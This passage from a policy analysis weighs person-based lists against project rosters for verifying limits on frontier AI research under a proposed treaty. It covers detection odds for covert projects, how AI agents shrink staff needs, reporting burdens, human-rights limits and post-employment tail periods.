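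For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper's experiments. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. None required training a whole model to show that it worked, although some needed hundreds of chips for a short test.

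Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could still have been developed under a strict limit on computing. Either a limit of eight H100 chips or a limit equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

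The figure for chips is less certain than the figure for operations. Barnett's catalogue gives a chip speed for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 14 of those are at or below the level of eight H100s. Depending on the other 13, the share of all 36 at or below that level could be from 39% to 75%. The catalogue lists operations for all 36 innovations, and 18 of them used fewer than 10^21.

Twenty-four of the 36 innovations used fewer than 10^22 operations across all their experiments, so none of their training runs would have required a report under the draft treaty written for MIRI. A treaty that required a roster only above the EU's threshold of 10^25 or California's 10^26 would have produced none for any of this research, because none of the 36 reached 10^24. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and suggests combining them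 with other measures, such as legal frameworks. His results strongly support covering researchers directly if a treaty restricts research as well as large training runs.

Newer research needed more computing power. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 10^22 operations in total, though not necessarily in any single run. Excluding innovations with negligible needs, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and chip capacity about doubled each year. If these trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. A low trigger would then catch much more research than it would have in 2020.

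But the researchers in Barnett's study had little reason to conserve resources. He expects people facing a limit to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that need fewer resources to test. His totals leave out unpublished failed experiments, so they understate what the researchers used, but they may still overstate what a careful group would need.

### Testing ideas at scale

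Researchers who find a promising idea still have to test it at a large scale. Scher cites a 2025 interview in which the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer said that many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in larger ones. He also cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Barnett acknowledges that only some of the papers he catalogued included large-scale tests.

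A group with eight chips might therefore collect a dozen promising ideas without knowing which would improve a frontier model. To find out, it would need its own large data centre or time on somebody else's. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder to develop an idea in secret and then use it openly. If the inspectors found such a method, the people on the project's roster could explain where it came from.

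The two kinds of coverage would thus help at different stages. A person-based list could help inspectors find people developing ideas on a few chips, while a project roster could help when someone tried those ideas on a large declared cluster. A state with a large secret data centre could complete both stages without a roster. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge in verifying research restrictions.

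### A simple model of detection

A short formula shows how coverage and the size of a project affect the chance of exposure. Suppose *n* people join a covert project, a share *c* of them are covered, and each covered person has a chance *q* of exposing the project in a given year. Someone picked at random from the staff then has a chance *cq* of exposing it. If each person acts independently, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *cq*)^*n*, so the chance of detection within a year is

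1 − (1 − *cq*)^*n*.

The table uses *q* = 1%, with *c* = 0.8 for a good person-based list and *c* = 0.1 for a project-based list, on which few of the covert staff would appear. All these inputs are invented, so the results are useful only for comparison.

| People in the covert project | 80% covered | 10% covered |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 91% | 26% |
| 30 | 21% | 3% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.5% |

The size of the project matters about as much as the coverage. When *cq* is small, the chance of detection depends almost entirely on *ncq*, the expected number of exposures per year. A project of 30 people with 80% coverage is therefore about as hard to detect as a project of 300 with 10% coverage. The chance of detecting the 30-person project rises from 21% in one year to 51% over three, although the project might finish before then.

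A state could reduce *c* by choosing people who are not on the list. If it cut the coverage of a 300-person project from 80% to 40%, the chance of detection would fall from 91% to 70%. That is still well above the 26% for project-based coverage, so even a person-based list with large gaps would have an advantage in this example.

The formula assumes that people who are not on a list never report anything, which is too pessimistic if the treaty protects all whistleblowers. Such protection would partly make up for the people a list misses. If each uncovered person has a 0.2% chance of exposing a 300-person project, one-fifth of the chance for a covered person, the chance of detection rises from 26% to 57% under project-based coverage, but only from 91% to 92% under person-based coverage.

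A more serious problem is the assumption that people act independently, because some factors affect the whole staff at once. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can select loyal staff and threaten people's families. Potential whistleblowers may also believe that the state would identify them, even if the verifiers protected their names well.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has screened and frightened its staff so thoroughly that nobody would talk. Otherwise, each covered person has a 2% chance of exposing the project. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of detecting a 300-person project with 80% coverage falls from 91% to 50%. Adding more people barely helps, because it doesn't change the 50% chance that nobody would talk. The 91% figure is therefore more realistic for a large company that breaks the rules than for a security service.

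### What happens when a project needs fewer people?

The effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends partly on the number of accomplices, as Baker and colleagues note. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could reduce that number. If agents allowed 30 people to do the work of 300, the chance of detection in the example would fall from 91% to 21%, even with an equally good list. With five people, it would be 4%.

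OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how far this has gone at one leading developer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

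In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents, which bears directly on *n*. Taken literally, this means 180 people with agents could do the work of 300 without them. The chance of detection would then fall from 91% to 76%, a much smaller drop than in the 30-person case. But the question was hypothetical, and people who use a tool every day may misjudge how well they could manage without it.

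Agents are also getting better at choosing experiments, which has been one of the main reasons to need experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each model chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code, which kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip.

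The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, meaning it needed less than half the chip time to reach a comparable score. A typical attempt cost about one-thirtieth as much. The efficiency estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results doubled only about every 15 months.

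These results matter for small covert groups because every experiment ran on a single chip. A group that could not recruit a good experimental researcher might be able to use a model instead. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and designed the tasks to give quick feedback and easily checked results. Frontier research often provides neither, and somebody still has to decide which problems are worth solving.

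Agents did much worse when they had to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique did, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covers only one innovation, but it is closer to what a covert research project would need than a test with a fixed problem and a clear score.

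Two other studies suggest the same. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the work human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The agents could often identify the directions a field was pursuing but had more trouble turning them into specific approaches. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also found that frontier agents had difficulty with open-ended research. Its authors call their findings tentative and acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI.

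Evidence about the overall pace of progress is more worrying for person-based checks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But this is an estimate of how much faster a company can go with its staff, and it does not show that half the staff could have kept up the old pace.

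Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. A covert project with such a system could have almost no researchers to interview. METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure, so treaty drafters should not count on a clear warning.

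As of December 2026, agents can take over much of the coding and monitoring in a research project, but they are still poor at inventing new methods. A covert project could therefore need fewer people than it would have two years ago, but it would still want some strong researchers. A person-based list is designed to include such people, so *c* might rise as *n* fell. A higher *c* would not make up for the loss of witnesses. Even if a list covered all 30 members of a small project, the chance of detection in the example would be only 26%.

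### AI agents and the people who remain

Both models cover people, so neither would list an AI agent, however much of the research it did. A treaty could require a project to name the AI systems it uses, but this would reveal less than naming staff because a developer can copy an agent, unlike an engineer. Finding one copy at work on a declared project doesn't show what other copies are doing.

Interviews would also work badly. Inspectors could question a model, but the copy they questioned might have no record of what another copy had done, and its operator could have altered it beforehand. Records from the chips that ran the agent would be better evidence, if inspectors knew about the chips.

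Scher thinks automation would help verification in one respect, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. Software could screen every request to a model and every output for signs of restricted research. But this would work only on monitored chips. Since running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would need to monitor nearly all the relevant clusters to be confident that no agent was doing banned research elsewhere.

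Even a highly automated project would need people to set the agents' goals, pay for the computing and keep the machines running. Somebody would also control access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that are needed to run a copy. Most of these people could fail a test of expertise in AI research. A roster based on access to the code, data or machines would include many of them, but only if the state had declared the project.

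A person-based list could be extended to people with access to the weights of any model that can do advanced AI research. Scher expects that automating restricted research would usually require both such a model and unmonitored chips, so inspectors would have good reason to know who could copy the weights. The list would be much less useful once someone had stolen or published the weights, because anyone with enough chips could then run the model.

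## What would each model cost in reporting and privacy?

Person-based coverage would include more of a covert project's staff than rosters would, but the reporting burden and loss of privacy depend on how many people it covers. With a strict expertise criterion, it would require about as many filings a year as rosters for the largest projects. With a criterion loose enough to include everyone who attends a top AI conference, it would require about 14 times as many. The loss of privacy also depends on how long people stay listed, because they leave a roster when their project ends but may stay for life on a list based on past work.

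### How many people could a list include?

The notes to Scher and colleagues' draft agreement give estimates for several groups, from fewer than 150 people to tens of millions.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People trusted to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget | Under 150 | One executive's judgement |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field |
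| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | Author lists, rounded up |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI websites and courses |

The smallest figure, 150, comes from a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who was counting the people he would trust with the money. A treaty could not use one executive's trust as a criterion, because another executive would name different people.

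The figure of 5,000 started with six author lists. Google's Gemini 1.5 report named 1,135 people, and the lists for GPT-5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 brought the total to 2,708. Scher and colleagues added nearly as many again, rounding up to 5,000 to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that had not published usable lists. The lists could also include someone twice if she changed companies, and they omit employees who worked only on other models.

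Headcounts from 2026 suggest that 5,000 is now too low. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026), an organisation chart published by The Information, puts OpenAI's headcount at roughly 4,500 in July. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI planned to grow to about 8,000, with many of the new jobs in product development and sales.

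These figures include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, and neither total comes with a count of technical employees. If half of the 9,800 people at the two companies were technical, that group alone would nearly equal the estimate of 5,000. A criterion that included all technical staff at leading companies would cover more people with every hiring round, even if the number of people with rare skills stayed the same. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable total for researchers relevant to frontier AI.

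### Counting the filings

Suppose that ten developers each run three declared projects a year. Each project has 500 people on its roster and 150 arrivals or departures during the year. The developers would file

10 × 3 × (500 + 150) = 19,500 entries.

A person-based list of 5,000 people who report every quarter would produce 20,000 reports a year. The project-based total of 19,500 entries and changes is similar partly because both models could cover the same people. If each of ten developers has 500 engineers who all work on its three projects, the project rosters would start with 15,000 entries for only 5,000 people. A single roster for each developer's whole programme would list each person once, which would reduce the total to 9,500 if the number of changes stayed at 4,500.

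| Rule | Calculation | Filings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rosters for 30 large projects | 30 × 650 | 19,500 |
| The same, plus 1,000 small projects with 20 people and 6 changes each | 19,500 + 1,000 × 26 | 45,500 |
| 5,000 experts reporting quarterly | 5,000 × 4 | 20,000 |
| 70,000 experts reporting quarterly | 70,000 × 4 | 280,000 |
| 70,000 experts reporting once a year | 70,000 × 1 | 70,000 |

All these inputs are invented except the two list sizes. With these inputs, the burden depends more on the breadth of the rule than on the choice of model. The compute trigger determines how broad the rosters are, while the expertise criterion does so for a person-based list. A low compute trigger could bring in many university groups and start-ups. Reporting less often also reduces the burden, but inspectors might then not learn of a job change for months.

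Filings are cheap compared with interviews. If each interview takes two inspectors half a day, including preparation and notes, and each inspector works 200 days a year, interviewing 5,000 people annually would require 25 inspectors. Interviewing 70,000 would require 350. At current salaries for international inspectors, the larger team would cost $28 million to $46 million a year. Governments would find it harder to recruit 350 people with the right skills than to pay them.

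### Who does the work?

Under project-based coverage, the developer's staff office handles most of the administration. The state forwards the roster and is responsible for its accuracy, and the people listed only have to attend interviews. The extra work would be negligible for a company with 5,000 employees, but a university group of 20 may have no one whose job includes filing paperwork.

Person-based coverage moves much of this work to individuals and governments. An engineer who leaves a company has to report her next job herself, and an independent researcher has no employer to remind her. The national agency has to search for people who have not come forward, explain the rules to them and handle appeals. These tasks would take far more staff for 70,000 people than for 5,000.

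The verifying body would have to match records from different countries, and names alone are a poor way to match them. Author lists from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, give only a surname and initials for some contributors.

The models also differ in who is responsible for mistakes. If a developer files a roster late, the company pays the fine, but if Ana, the engineer who became a university teacher, forgets a quarterly report, she has broken the rule herself. A treaty that created personal duties would need a mild response to lateness, such as a reminder and a second deadline, with serious penalties reserved for deliberate concealment.

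### False alarms

Inspectors will sometimes investigate people who have done nothing wrong, perhaps because an employer changed its name or someone took six months off. If this happens to 1% of listed people each year, a list of 5,000 would lead to 50 mistaken investigations and a list of 70,000 would lead to 700.

A longer list may also catch more real violators, but the gain can be small. Imagine a covert project with 20 members. The shorter list includes 16 of them, the longer one includes all 20, and inspectors' checks flag half of the project members on each list within a year. The shorter list would give inspectors eight real cases among 58 flagged people, or about one in seven, and the longer list would give them ten among 710, or one in 71. With the longer list, they would investigate 650 more innocent people to find two more members of the project.

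An innocent person's risk of an unjustified investigation also grows with time on the list. At the same 1% annual rate, the chance of at least one is 2% over two years on a project roster and 26% over 30 years on a person-based list.

Inspectors could usually resolve a false alarm faster if the person is on a project's roster, because the site has access logs and her colleagues can say where she was. A researcher between jobs may have only her own account and her bank statements as evidence. To clear herself, she might have to reveal an illness, a failed business or a family problem unrelated to AI.

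### Limits in human-rights law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty adopted in 1966, protects several freedoms that a list of people could affect. Article 12 allows people lawfully in a country to move around it and choose where to live, and allows everyone to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict these freedoms only by law and only when necessary for certain purposes, such as national security, public order or the rights of others. Article 17 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence.

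In General Comment No. 27 (1999), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said that a restriction under Article 12 must be proportionate and the least intrusive measure that would achieve its purpose. The Committee specifically rejected stopping people from leaving a country merely because they hold state secrets. By the same reasoning, a state could not justify a general travel ban on AI researchers merely by pointing to what they know.

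Requiring a researcher to report a new country of residence is much easier to defend than requiring her to ask permission first, which would directly restrict her movement. Continuous location tracking would leave her free to travel but seriously interfere with her privacy, and a government would have to explain why a yearly confirmation of her address was not enough.

Project-based duties are easier to justify because they come with a particular job, and an engineer who finds them intolerable can take another one. If coverage depends on past work, she may have chosen that work years before the treaty existed. A state would need stronger reasons to impose the same duties on her, and those reasons would weaken as her knowledge became outdated.

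The Covenant would protect people unevenly. The United States has ratified it but declared that its main provisions do not take effect in American courts without further legislation. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Since these two countries would lead the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the limits would need to be in the AI treaty itself.

### Misuse and the effect on careers

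Scher acknowledges that without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse measures for verifying research restrictions, and the risks he lists include political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. Whistleblower channels carry relatively little of this risk, but his proposed measures also include searches of homes and computers, sting operations, and intelligence gathering that extends to people close to a researcher. With a list of names, a government would know whom to target with these measures.

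Person-based coverage is easier for a government to abuse, because the government must judge who counts as an expert. If a computer scientist criticised her government's use of facial recognition, officials could declare that her skills make her high-risk, then demand her research plans and repeatedly call her in for interviews. They would find it harder to put her on the roster of a training project, because the developer's logs would show that she has no access to its code or machines.

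Such abuse does more harm when the penalties are severe. Scher and colleagues suggest that they may need to be, and raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Their draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, including dismissal, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement. A researcher who is on a list but has nothing to report would not have this protection. Extending it to every covered person would be a simple improvement.

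Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create some authoritarian risk, but they think it would create less than the present course does. They may be right about the agreement as a whole, but a list of individuals might not be worth the risk it adds, since a version of the agreement that relied on chip monitoring and whistleblowers could leave out the list.

Coverage could also discourage people from entering the field. The draft is meant to discourage restricted research, but a student cannot always tell which lawful projects will later make her subject to coverage. The engineer in the earlier example would pay $5,000 a year to avoid interviews and job reports, so two years on a roster would cost her the equivalent of $10,000, and 30 years on a person-based list would cost $150,000. An engineer who earns $1 million a year might accept either, but a doctoral student choosing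 between language models and medical imaging might not. Universities could therefore lose people who would have studied how to make AI safer.

Researchers who stayed might become harder to find. If a name on a paper could lead to decades of reporting, some would ask their employers to leave them off the author list. Inspectors would then lose one of the best independent records for checking a state's declaration. No study has measured these effects for an AI treaty, but they would probably be stronger under person-based coverage because its duties last longer.

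### What the proposed safeguards leave unsolved

Confidentiality is the most obvious safeguard. Scher and colleagues would keep sensitive information in verification reports as confidential as possible, and they note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Such penalties deter employees from leaking, but they don't protect the list from hackers or apply to governments that have a right to read it. Under the draft, the central technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, including declarations and registers.

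Stricter secrecy can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the intelligence-sharing rule that nobody may pass information to a third party without the consent of the agency that supplied it. Even oversight bodies can count as third parties. If a foreign agency wrongly reported that Ana had joined a covert project, she and the panel hearing her appeal might never see the accusation.

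Narrow interview questions limit what inspectors can learn by accident. Asking only about restricted research works if the answer is clearly no. But if a researcher has found a way to train medical models more cheaply, inspectors have to hear what the method is to decide whether it is restricted.

An observer from the researcher's home state could prevent misconduct by foreign interviewers but might also intimidate her, as the experience in Iraq suggests. A recording that only an independent reviewer could open might protect her from the interviewers without putting an official in the room, but she would have to trust the reviewer.

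Scher suggests that searches be approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. He also proposes software that would screen code and research documents and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would see much less private material. Inspectors would still have to confirm that a company ran the software on everything and that nobody had found a way to fool it. Neither safeguard would determine who belongs on the list.

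### What would rivals learn?

A roster shows where a developer is putting its people. If a project grew from 200 to 500 people in three months, a rival could infer that the developer had raised its ambitions. If 40 of the new staff specialised in connecting distant data centres, the rival could guess how the developer planned to train its next model. Removing job titles would hide some of this, but an intelligence agency could reconstruct many of the titles from publications and professional profiles.

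An expert list would reveal where a country's talent is, how many people could work on frontier AI, which universities trained them and which skills were scarce. Unlike a project roster, it would stay useful to recruiters, spies and would-be attackers after a project ended.

Some of this information is already public. Palazzolo's downloadable chart names more than 30 influential people at OpenAI. DeepSeek also publishes departures. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) put an asterisk beside contributors who had left the team by June, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did the same in September. At least two people without an asterisk on the earlier list had one on the later list, so readers could see that they had left, though not where they had gone. For developers this open, a treaty list would mainly add the names of less prominent staff, their current assignments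 and their next employers.

Secret government work is a harder problem for person-based coverage. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that future treaties may have to cover some of those uses. If a well-known expert joins an intelligence agency, a truthful job report reveals her employer. A blank entry may lead rivals to guess it, and a false one breaks the treaty. Exempting such jobs would let a covert project hire experts without reporting them. If the agency has no declared project, project-based coverage avoids this problem only by not covering her.

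Smaller countries would have their own reason to object. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, they would send their experts' names to the United States and China, whose companies are among the most likely to offer those experts jobs. A state with 40 leading experts would lose a quarter of them if a foreign company hired ten.

Delaying disclosure would be a partial remedy. Scher describes a cryptographically signed ledger that would let inspectors audit a company's code later, and a state could treat a list of people similarly. It would combine the list with a long random number, compute a short digital fingerprint of the result and give inspectors only the fingerprint. The random number would prevent rivals from testing guesses about the names. If a dispute arose, the state would disclose the list and inspectors could confirm that nobody had changed it. Until then, however, inspectors could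 not use the list to choose whom to interview or to notice that anyone had left.

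## What happens to people between projects?

An engineer who leaves a declared project still knows how to train a frontier model. A covert employer could recruit her a week later, and under project-based coverage no roster would show it. A tail period would keep her on the roster for some time after she leaves, so its value depends largely on its length.

A halt to frontier training would put many people in this position at once. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the research firm Zeki Data tracks 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Some would keep their jobs, because the draft treaty written for MIRI would still allow companies to run existing models and train small ones. But the rosters of the largest projects would close, ending pure project-based coverage for everyone on them just as demand for their skills collapsed.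 A 12-month tail of coverage would only postpone this, because it would run out for all of them at about the same time.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could leave experts unemployed. They suggest incentives as well as penalties, pointing to the grants for former Soviet weapons scientists. They also cite Project Overcast, a secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for paying researchers well to act in a state's interest.

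### One career under three rules

Emil, a hypothetical engineer, works on a declared training run from January to June 2027. He then teaches at a university until March 2028, and after that works until December 2028 at a start-up whose models are too small to declare. In January 2029 he joins another declared run.

| Period | Emil's job | Project-based coverage | With a 12-month tail | Person-based coverage |
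|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | Declared run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| July 2027–March 2028 | University | No | Yes | Yes |
| April–June 2028 | Start-up | No | Yes | Yes |
| July–December 2028 | Start-up | No | No | Yes |
| From January 2029 | Declared run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Length of gap** | | **18 months** | **6 months** | **None** |

The tail covers all nine months of Emil's teaching but only three of his nine months at the start-up, where he is more likely to be developing new training methods. An 18-month tail would cover the rest of his time there, but any fixed tail would eventually run out if he never returned to a declared project. The last column assumes that Emil reports his jobs truthfully.

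The treaty would have to specify when the tail begins. If it begins on Emil's last day on the project, he has a date he can rely on. If it begins when the whole project ends, a developer would find it harder to shorten someone's coverage by moving him off the roster early, but Emil might wait years to learn when his duties end.

### How often do people leave?

The venture capital firm SignalFire looked at people AI companies hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people left at a steady rate, those figures correspond to annual departure rates of about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20%.

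Many people who leave would soon be on another roster. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki's data. Some of the other 40% went to other large developers.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people a tail would cover. If 12% of the 20,900 staff left their employers each year, and 40% of those went somewhere with no declared project, about 1,000 people a year would drop off the rosters. A tail of *T* years would add about 1,000 × *T* people to the list if none of them returned to a declared project in that time. A 12-month tail would add about 1,000 people and a 30-month tail about 2,500. A 30-year tail would eventually add about 30,000, so the list would contain more former staff than current ones.

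Between projects, some people leave their company and others are reassigned within it. The paper on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein structure prediction system, has 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the company had moved most of the original authors to other work during the previous year, including nuclear fusion. Someone who moved from a declared language model to fusion would drop off a roster without changing employer.

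Prominent researchers also leave to found companies. Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop. A new company may need months to raise money and obtain chips before its first large training run, and until then no project roster would include its founders.

Some founders later return to large developers, as Emil does. Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI researcher, left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, in July 2026. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The start-up's founders had spent about three to four years on average at OpenAI before leaving, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026).

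### Paid leave and non-compete clauses

Some people between projects are still on a payroll. Google DeepMind has used non-compete clauses that bar departing staff from joining a rival while the company keeps paying them. Former employees cited in heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* say that six months is common and that some senior researchers have had to wait a year.

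A roster based on access to code and machines would drop these people on the first day of their leave. Their employer would still know how to reach them, so the treaty could keep them on the roster until their salaries stopped, with little extra work.

Drafters should not rely on this arrangement lasting. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, and on 9 October 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law to stop them from obstructing recruitment, according to *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law* (James, 2026). Twenty founders had called for an end to such clauses, long notice periods and paid leave in an open letter from an AI start-up. Britain's AI minister said the government would also look at notice periods, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

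A tail period would restrict people much less than these clauses do. Emil could take any lawful job, as long as he said what it was.

### Travel permits in China

China restricts foreign travel by some AI experts, whether or not they are between projects. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring certain staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but did not need permission. The report relies on unnamed sources and appears in full in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026).

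According to those sources, officials select people for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer. If this is right, China already has a kind of person-based list, though it is meant to keep expertise at home rather than to reassure other states.

*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarizes a later Bloomberg report that, by late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. The restrictions are not a general travel ban, and it is unclear how many families they affect. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

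New border rules that took effect on 15 September allow China to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). A citizen who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after returning. China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

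Travel permits make it harder for a foreign covert project to recruit a Chinese engineer, but they don't stop her own government from recruiting her. They could also prevent inspectors from interviewing her abroad, as Hans Blix had planned to do with Iraqi scientists. A treaty would need to forbid governments from using its list to decide who needs a permit.

### How quickly does know-how go out of date?

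The length of a tail should depend on how long a person's knowledge remains useful to a covert project. Nobody appears to have measured this directly, but companies' behaviour gives some clues. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some strategically sensitive papers by six months. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) quotes a description of a year away from the field as "forever in AI". Together with the non-compete clauses, this suggests that a secret loses much of its commercial value within 6 to 12 months.

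If algorithmic progress continues at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, someone whose methods are *t* years old needs 3^t times as much compute for the same result as someone with the newest methods.

| Time since leaving | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 3 times |
| 18 months | 5 times |
| 30 months | 16 times |

A company competing for customers could hardly accept a threefold disadvantage, but a state with a large secret data centre might. Inspectors also care whether an engineer could help build a dangerous model at all, not whether her methods are the best available. If a model from 2027 was dangerous, the method for training it would still be dangerous in 2030, and cheaper chips could make it easier to use. The commercial evidence therefore supports a minimum tail of about a year. A tail of two to three years seems more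 reasonable if research continues, because by then outdated methods would seriously handicap most covert projects.

A halt to algorithmic research would stop this disadvantage from growing, but automation could still make an engineer's expertise irrelevant before it was out of date. According to Axios, some researchers worry that their skills will lose value as AI systems take over more of the work of developing models.

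### Former intelligence officers

For a period after people leave sensitive intelligence jobs, U.S. law (50 U.S.C. § 3073a) limits the security-related work they may do for foreign governments. The official reason is that such work can give those governments access to former employees' experience and expertise, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*. Each agency head decides which jobs the law covers, based on access to exceptionally sensitive information.

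For 30 months after leaving, a former officer may not do security-related work for any foreign government, or for a company that such a government controls or largely finances. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. Her former agency can waive either ban for up to five years at a time if it decides the work would not harm national security. Time under a waiver does not count toward the 30 months.

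She must also report any such job when she accepts it and at least once a year afterwards, with no end date. Deliberately failing to report can lead to five years in prison. The original law, passed in 2014, required reports for up to two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. Congress thus turned a temporary duty into a lifelong one within eight years, and an AI treaty could face similar pressure.

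It is hard to tell how well people comply. The Director of National Intelligence must tell Congress each year how many former staff hold foreign jobs and certify that, as far as agency heads know, all of them are obeying the law. No compliance figures appear to be public, and the certification can miss violations because a former officer who hides a foreign job files no report, just like one who doesn't have a foreign job.

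An AI treaty could avoid this ambiguity by having everyone in the tail period submit a short confirmation each year, even if nothing had changed. Inspectors would then know whom to contact when a confirmation did not arrive.

### Retired athletes

Anti-doping authorities mostly leave athletes alone after they retire, then check them again before they return to competition. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) requires leading athletes in a "registered testing pool" to tell testers where to find them. The authority to test them ends when they retire.

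An athlete from the pool who wants to compete again must give six months' written notice and be available for testing in the meantime. She may also have to report her whereabouts during those months, as New Zealand's rules specify (Sport Integrity Commission, *5. Testing and Investigations*). If she competes too soon, she normally loses those results. WADA can waive the notice period where it would be unfair, and she can appeal a refusal. Someone who retires during a doping ban must give notice equal to the unserved part of the ban or six months, whichever is longer.

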